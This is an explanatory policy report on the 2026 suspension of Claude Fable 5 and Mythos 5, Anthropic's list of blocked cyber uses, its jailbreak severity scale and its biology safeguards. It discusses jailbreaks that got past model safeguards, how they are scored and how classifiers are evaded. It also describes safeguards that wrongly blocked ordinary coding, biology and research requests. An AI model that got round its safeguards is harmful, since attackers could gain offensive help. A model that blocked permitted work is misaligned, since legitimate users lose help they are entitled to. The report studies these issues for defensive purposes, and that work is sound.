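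This would help with the most common kind of error, a flaw in the test that its designers have missed. It would protect less against government pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would select the centres and already pays for much of their work. A centre might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its benchmark was wrong. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. If the assessor had to work within the 30 days of access, the NSA would have less time for its own work.

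Liu also recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network or a maker of open-source software cannot now tell whether it qualifies for early access, or why the government chose a competitor. The criteria would probably be easier to introduce than the assessors, because NIST could write them without revealing anything about the test.

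## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump ordered the voluntary cyber tests, the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from offering two AI models to foreigners. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department had published no standard for the models to meet, and officials gave several different accounts of what was wrong with them.

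### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model for cyber defence.

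It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

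Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, use interviews with people on various sides to reconstruct what followed. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The account of these calls comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and the company would not discuss the calls. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

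An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to do so, and received no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter is the best-documented part of the suspension. The department did not publish it, but Reuters saw a copy and Bloomberg printed the text. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He did not tell the company to cut off Americans, but it did so because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

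A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. It made no exception for Fable 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### The government's security case

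In the first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Mayer Brown questions the legal basis for the controls but accepts that public knowledge of the models' offensive abilities gave this fear a factual basis. Anthropic had limited access to the first Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. If a jailbreak gave a hostile intelligence service the same ability, officials could not undo the damage by acting later. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier AI.

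Some of the government's concerns predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

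*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Such a concern, unlike a jailbreak of Fable 5, would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and relied mainly on the choice of customers for protection.

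Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. The presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), Amodei argued in three phone calls that the jailbreak did not let people use the model without its guardrails. Both accounts could be true, because a company that thinks a finding is minor may well decline to withdraw its product over it.

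Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official defence of the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

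### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. If there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, the second power lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

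Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly common. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. But it had never used one to keep a product from every foreign national, and the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers only a defined set of countries.

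The main dispute is whether people who send questions to a model on an American server receive an export. Export law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user of Fable 5 never sees its code or weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

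The government could answer that access gives the technology away gradually, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. Engineers can similarly reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government's position is much stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because the weights probably count as technology.

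The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop a regulated item. This would suit testing better because an evaluator could compare a model's answers with the control list, which already covers some technical information for developing intrusion software. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not specify any type of answer.

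The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the law as unsettled.

### What the model had failed

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the shutdown, that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Lutnick specified whom he was worried about, but the letter does not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The published accounts contain no sign of a baseline or a pass mark.

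Officials' other remarks imply at least three different standards:

- One administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This is a capability rule. Fable 5's underlying model would have been over the bar on the day of its release, with or without a jailbreak.
- The demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak is a safeguard rule.
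- A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. That is a judgement about the company, which no test of the model could confirm or refute.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick which standard he had used. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of the people who prepared them and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether the department had tested all the models against one standard. In August, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) still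 referred to "an undisclosed national security concern".

### Safeguards that nobody can bypass

During the negotiations, officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that could not be bypassed, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. If that demand is taken literally, no test could show that Anthropic had met it, but the officials may have meant something looser, such as a reliable fix for the technique they knew about.

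Unsuccessful attacks can lower the estimate of a safeguard's failure rate, but never to zero. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Amazon's researchers reported a narrower jailbreak within two days of the launch.

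Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard. A red team that made 3,000 independent attempts would probably find nothing:

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or a 74% chance of a clean record.

If the public then made a million similar attempts, about 100 would succeed.

Proving mathematically that a model never gives a harmful answer would first require an exact definition of a harmful answer, and the two sides disagreed about whether the answers in Amazon's report were harmful. A model that refused every request involving code would be very hard to misuse for hacking, but it would be useless to programmers.

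Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company has an interest in a standard it can meet, but Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts also know of no technical fix. A demand modelled on the British principles for evaluating safeguards would have specified the attackers, tasks and effort, which would have made it easier to test.

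### An outside reading of Amazon's report

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had served on the American expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concludes that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work. She argues that removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She compares the directive to the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which also unintentionally covered much defensive work.

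The disagreement is partly about how to describe the model's output. Amazon's researchers described it as information that someone could use in a cyberattack. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs. All three descriptions can be accurate, because a script that tests whether a flaw has been repaired often has to trigger it.

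Moussouris is well qualified to judge whether the behaviour is normal in cyber defence. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so others could not check her reading of it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She said the other signatories had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of how serious the jailbreak was.

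### The evidence behind the return

Anthropic tested other models on the problems in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

If these results are right, the answers in the report gave an attacker no uplift over models already on the market. The results also weaken the argument about Chinese military intelligence, because American export controls could not stop it from using Kimi K2.7. But they do not show what the jailbreak could have done on harder problems. According to Moussouris, the flaws in the report were either already known or planted for the exercise, and a task that every model can do cannot measure how much better the best one is. A stronger test would have tried the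 technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

Outsiders would have had difficulty running such a test on the public model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, even before the shutdown, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

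The second piece of evidence was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It does not give the number of cases or say how varied they were. The figure covers only one technique, so it shows that Anthropic fixed the known problem but is little evidence about other jailbreaks.

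Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no false positive rate, so nobody outside the company can weigh the disruption from false alarms against the benefit of the fix. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model even at launch. Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after the models returned.

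When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user might still get a similar answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. This arrangement makes sense if the purpose is to limit access only to abilities that Fable 5 has and weaker models don't, but it would make much less sense if the answers in Amazon's report had been dangerous in themselves.

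The third piece of evidence comes from CAISI. Anthropic says that the agency's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats this verdict and also attributes it to the company. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, so its opinion carries more weight than the company's own tests, but Anthropic reports no scores, methods or hours of testing. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the government's case for the suspension must have depended on something else, such as a demand for perfection or a worry about who was using Mythos 5.

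Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but says it was unclear what had changed officials' minds. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic mentioned in the letter, which Reuters saw. None of them is a test result: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

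Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needed a trusted process to check it, and wants Congress to create an agency for such reviews. Anthropic drew the narrower lesson that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

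## Anthropic's published list of blocked uses and its severity scale for jailbreaks

In early July 2026, as Claude Fable 5 returned from its 18-day suspension, Anthropic published a list of cyber uses that the model's classifiers should or should not block, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The company offered both for discussion with governments, researchers and other developers. While the EU code of practice has a single entry for cyber offence, Anthropic's list has 35 entries in four classes, so outsiders can examine each boundary separately.

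### The four classes

| Class | Broad examples | Anthropic's reason | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Professionals do this work daily, but only context separates them from intruders | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
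| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits an activity if it has relatively little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to very great harm. Any one of these is enough, so some prohibited activities have real defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly use techniques for evading detection to test whether their own monitoring works. Anthropic still blocks help with these techniques because they could do great harm and are common in real attacks.

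In July, Fable 5 was meant to block both prohibited and high-risk requests, so an ordinary user would have noticed no difference between them. The distinction matters for people Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, including Mythos 5.1.

Some activities fit more than one class. Anthropic classifies taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but debugging it as prohibited. An analyst might ask why a captured sample crashes on a test machine, and the answer would help both the analyst and the criminal who wrote the malware. The 2013 export controls on intrusion software had a similar problem with the sandboxes that antivirus companies use.

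A deceptive email that delivers malware is prohibited, but a scam email without malware is outside the scope of the cyber classifiers, although other classifiers may block it. Getting Fable 5 to write ordinary scam emails would therefore not show that its cyber safeguards had failed.

### The safety margin

A developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose the classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the developer blocks everything above 50, it will miss harmful requests that score 40. Lowering the limit to 20 would catch them, but would also block many harmless requests that score between 20 and 50.

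Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would frustrate users.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- A *minor* jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which is probably harmless anyway.
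- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

With a wide margin, more of the successful attacks will be minor. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, including the one from Amazon's researchers. A count of successful jailbreaks is hard to interpret, because a developer that widens its margin could see more reported jailbreaks even though its model has become safer.

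Classifiers can also interrupt people with ordinary questions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary by a security practitioner, describes how Fable 5's classifier interrupted a search for recent research on jailbreaks and passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. This was probably a false positive, because Anthropic lists education and high-level descriptions of cyber activity as benign.

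### What a tester could decide from the prompt

A third-party evaluator could use the list to label test requests, but a prompt alone is not always enough.

| Entry | Is the prompt enough? | What else the tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Writing ransomware | Usually | Nothing |
| Moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Often not | Who owns the data and what they agreed to |
| Penetration testing, on Fable 5 | Yes, because the model should refuse everyone | Nothing |
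| Penetration testing, on a model for vetted users | No | The user's identity and the system owner's permission |
| Finding flaws that other models can't find | No | Results from other models on the same code |
| Debugging ordinary software | Usually | Nothing |

Banning all penetration testing can make the rule easier to test. Whether a penetration test is legitimate depends on the system owner's permission, which an evaluator can't verify from a prompt but doesn't need to if the model should refuse every request. But the ban also stops honest professionals from using the model for this work. Once Anthropic admits vetted users, an evaluator has to test the vetting as well as the classifier, and even a vetted user could attack a system without its owner's permission.

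The low-risk class creates a different difficulty. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and block a large fraction, but gives no figure for either. A tester therefore can't count an individual block or answer as a mistake. Suppose an evaluator sends Fable 5 100 requests from each class and gets these results:

- Prohibited: 99 blocked.
- High-risk dual use: 96 blocked.
- Low-risk dual use: 55 blocked.
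- Benign: 12 blocked.

The classifiers missed 5 of the 200 requests that they should have blocked, a false negative rate of 2.5%. The false positive rate is 12% if the evaluator leaves out the low-risk requests, and (55 + 12) ÷ 200 = 33.5% if the evaluator counts them as harmless. An evaluator could leave such requests out of the score, as NIST does with 600 of the 1,000 sequences in its tests of DNA suppliers, but should then report them separately because they matter a great deal to the defenders who send them.

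Anthropic's list describes what the classifiers should do, but it also sets no maximum error rate for any class, and the company warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change. An evaluator could measure how closely Fable 5 follows the list but could not declare that the model had passed.

### Flaws that other models cannot find

The hardest entry to test is "high-uplift vulnerability finding". Anthropic wanted to allow some searches for software flaws, because defenders need them. It shares security specialists' long-standing view that responsible disclosure of a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. In July it wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that many widely available models could find, but not those that only Fable 5 could find. Even for permitted flaws, the model was not supposed to generate exploits automatically, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published bug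 report or a security patch.

This definition has a sound purpose, since a model adds little danger by finding flaws that free tools already find, but it is hard to apply. When a user submits code, nobody may know yet whether it contains a flaw, let alone one that other models would miss. A classifier could check the model's answer instead of the request, but it would still have to estimate what other models could have found.

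A tester with plenty of time could run the other models on the same code, but would need to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose an older model finds a certain flaw in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

That tester would put the flaw in the high-risk class. An attacker who ran the same model 50 times would have a 92% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so Fable 5 would add very little.

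The definition also leaves a gap between flaws that "no other model can identify" and those that many models can find. If two rival models can find a flaw, one evaluator might class it as high-risk and another as low-risk. Both labels could be out of date within a week if another company released a better model.

In September Anthropic largely dropped this boundary for its next public model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the model can be used to discover software vulnerabilities. The safeguards still redirect exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning of *binaries*, which are finished programs without readable source code. The company describes the newly permitted searches as defensive work. The announcement gives no evidence that rival models had caught up.

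The new boundary is much easier to test, because a tester can see whether a user has submitted source code or a binary without running another model. The boundary also makes some practical sense, because companies usually have the source code of their own software, while intruders often have only the finished program. But anyone can download the source code of open-source software, so having the code doesn't prove good intentions.

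Anthropic reports that the updated cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often in an average session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Elsewhere in the announcement, it describes the same 60% as a fall in false positives, which is a different quantity. Some of the searches that Fable 5 blocked in July were correctly blocked under the list at the time, and became false positives only when Anthropic changed its policy. An evaluator would have to grade both versions of the classifier against the same list to find out whether it had improved.

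### How the severity scale works

Jailbreaks are likely to remain a problem. Resilient Cyber cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers and officials therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks matter most. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes.

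| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
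| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting AI models. A jailbreak could therefore give expert hackers valuable help but require a specialist in language models to operate it. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain, because an attacker still needs hacking expertise to pick out the few good answers.

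The evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and the highest totals fall at CJS-4. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example from each end of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, of a kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

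Two rules can override the total. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. In all other cases, the evaluator may use judgement to raise the calculated level but may never lower it.

The zero-gain rule prevents alarm over a jailbreak that only reveals textbook material. It could also have cleared Anthropic in its dispute with the government, because weaker models could match the answers in Amazon's report. An evaluator who judged only those answers would probably rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though testing the technique on harder flaws might reveal a real gain. The scale would be more convincing if it specified how thoroughly an evaluator must test a jailbreak before rating it CJS-0.

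The rule about judgement corrects a weakness in adding the scores. If all four axes use whole numbers, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might let an expert find a devastating flaw, while the second might give a few more people a slight advantage. Anthropic allows a higher level if a jailbreak produces something very serious, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It also allows a higher level if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

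Judgement can only raise the level, so a company can't calculate a level of critical for a jailbreak and then lower it. The company could still choose low scores for the calculation, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a technique takes "a great deal" of skilled prompting.

Measurements by outsiders could reduce that disagreement. In July 2026 the safety organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A cost in dollars is easier to compare than a score for "ease", but it is a poor measure of capability gain, so a cheap jailbreak could still be a minor one.

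### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on many servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at different times.

If no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, the jailbreak would give an attacker something new and valuable, so it would score high for capability gain. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but an evaluator could use judgement to raise the final level because the affected software was so widely used.

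Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbroken model that finds it provides no capability gain and the result is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in rating comes only from the changed baseline.

A score of zero means that the jailbreak gives attackers no extra help, though the flaw itself can still do harm. Attackers exploited Log4Shell heavily after it became public, for example, and some old servers may still be vulnerable. Because the score depends on what other tools can already do, a CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without them, a later reader can't tell whether a score changed because the evaluators disagreed or because the available tools improved.

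The moving baseline also means that if each new model is only slightly more capable than existing ones, a jailbreak of any of them might get a low score for capability gain. After several releases, attackers could have far more powerful help than they started with, even though no single jailbreak looked severe. Anthropic also counts other AI models as existing tools, but does not make clear whether this includes models that have to be jailbroken first. If it does, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of another company's models.

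California and New York partly avoid this problem because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes other AI models from public sources. That baseline is more stable, but a jailbreak would count as adding danger even if every free chatbot gave the same answer.

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN leaves out the baseline altogether. Its JEF score, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the share of vendors affected (25%), the share of models affected (15%), the range of subjects on which the technique works (30%) and the danger of the output (30%). Suppose a technique works on one vendor in five, a tenth of the models tested and half of the subjects, and its output scores 0.8 for danger:

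10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 4.55.

If it worked on every vendor and model, the score would rise to 7.9. This formula is easier to repeat than Anthropic's and would suit a company that wants to know which techniques threaten the whole industry. Anthropic's scale measures something more relevant to a government worried about what attackers gain, though the result is harder to obtain.

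### Criticism and adoption

Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS. For years, US agencies had to use CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected machine. CISA has since replaced those requirements with a decision method that considers such circumstances.

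Anthropic's scale has a similar gap. A jailbreak is much more dangerous if the model can operate a company's live systems than if it only answers customers' questions. The developer may not know where every customer has installed its model, so customers would have to do part of the assessment themselves. Based on experience with CVSS, Resilient Cyber expects most wouldn't.

The commentary also questions whether companies should control the scale that others use to judge them. It recommends an organisation with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, whose founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and Anthropic. The practitioner who wrote the commentary is also a founding member and so has an interest in the recommendation, but the concern about companies' conflicts of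 interest is reasonable.

A severity scale for jailbreaks is useful only if people can report the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic opened a channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises the company for tightly restricting its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear findings. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the severity of the risks. Another possible reason is that a report about weapons may contain dangerous information. That would justify tighter handling, but not the lack of a clear route to the right team.

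By September, Anthropic had reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards after tests by its own staff and outside organisations. The wording matches the top of the CJS scale, but the announcement gives no scores for the jailbreaks that testers did find, so readers can't tell whether the worst of them was minor or just below critical.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum includes competitors of Anthropic such as OpenAI, an early member, and Meta, which joined in 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. A common scale would make the companies'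 reports easier to compare, although they would still be helping to write the standard for judging their own products.

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. But even if everyone accepted its severity scale, governments would still have to decide whether any level justified suspending a model, and what evidence would justify restoring it.

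### The cost of a wide boundary in biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model, a switch the company calls a *fallback*. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update gave users more help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and gave doctors more help with clinical work.

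Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The line between allowed and blocked requests is hard to draw because useful research often involves dangerous material. Scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

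Anthropic made the change by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asking experts for comments. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. The improvement therefore came largely from a more exact definition. Anthropic had released Fable 5 before finishing this work because waiting would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

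That choice caused problems mostly for people with biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. If the mix of requests stayed the same, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic no longer saw a need to block.

In September Anthropic described the 85% figure as a fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower category than all biology-related fallbacks. For example, if there had been 1,000 fallbacks, 900 of them on elementary questions, an 85% cut in the total would leave 150. An 85% cut in the elementary group alone would leave 135 of those plus the other 100, or 235 in all.

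Neither version gives the share of harmless requests that the model blocks, and Anthropic's announcement of the change omits how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Outsiders have begun to measure these misses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, which was 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A model that blocked nearly all biology, as Fable 5 did at launch, should do very well on such a test, so a fair comparison would also need the share of ordinary biology questions that each model refuses.

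### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by what they can do, whereas Anthropic's list of blocked uses is mainly useful for testing safeguards. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important flaws.

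The biology level compares the model with the tools available in 2021. That year is fixed, so unlike a CJS score, a model's level can't fall just because rivals have improved. But a new model could count as High even if it added nothing to what people can already get from free models.

OpenAI used its levels in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), a study of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The further-trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level for biological risk. A list of blocked requests would have helped little in deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

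## Proposals for government hazard levels checked by outside examiners

Anthropic's list of blocked uses and OpenAI's capability levels are company documents that each company can rewrite. Several American proposals from the second half of 2026 would have the federal government define the danger and someone other than the developer check the safeguards. They differ on who should check and whether a bad result should keep a model off the market.

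### A published hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short policy proposal with no named author, begins by comparing AI with nuclear facilities. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories that each require their own safeguards, whereas AI developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

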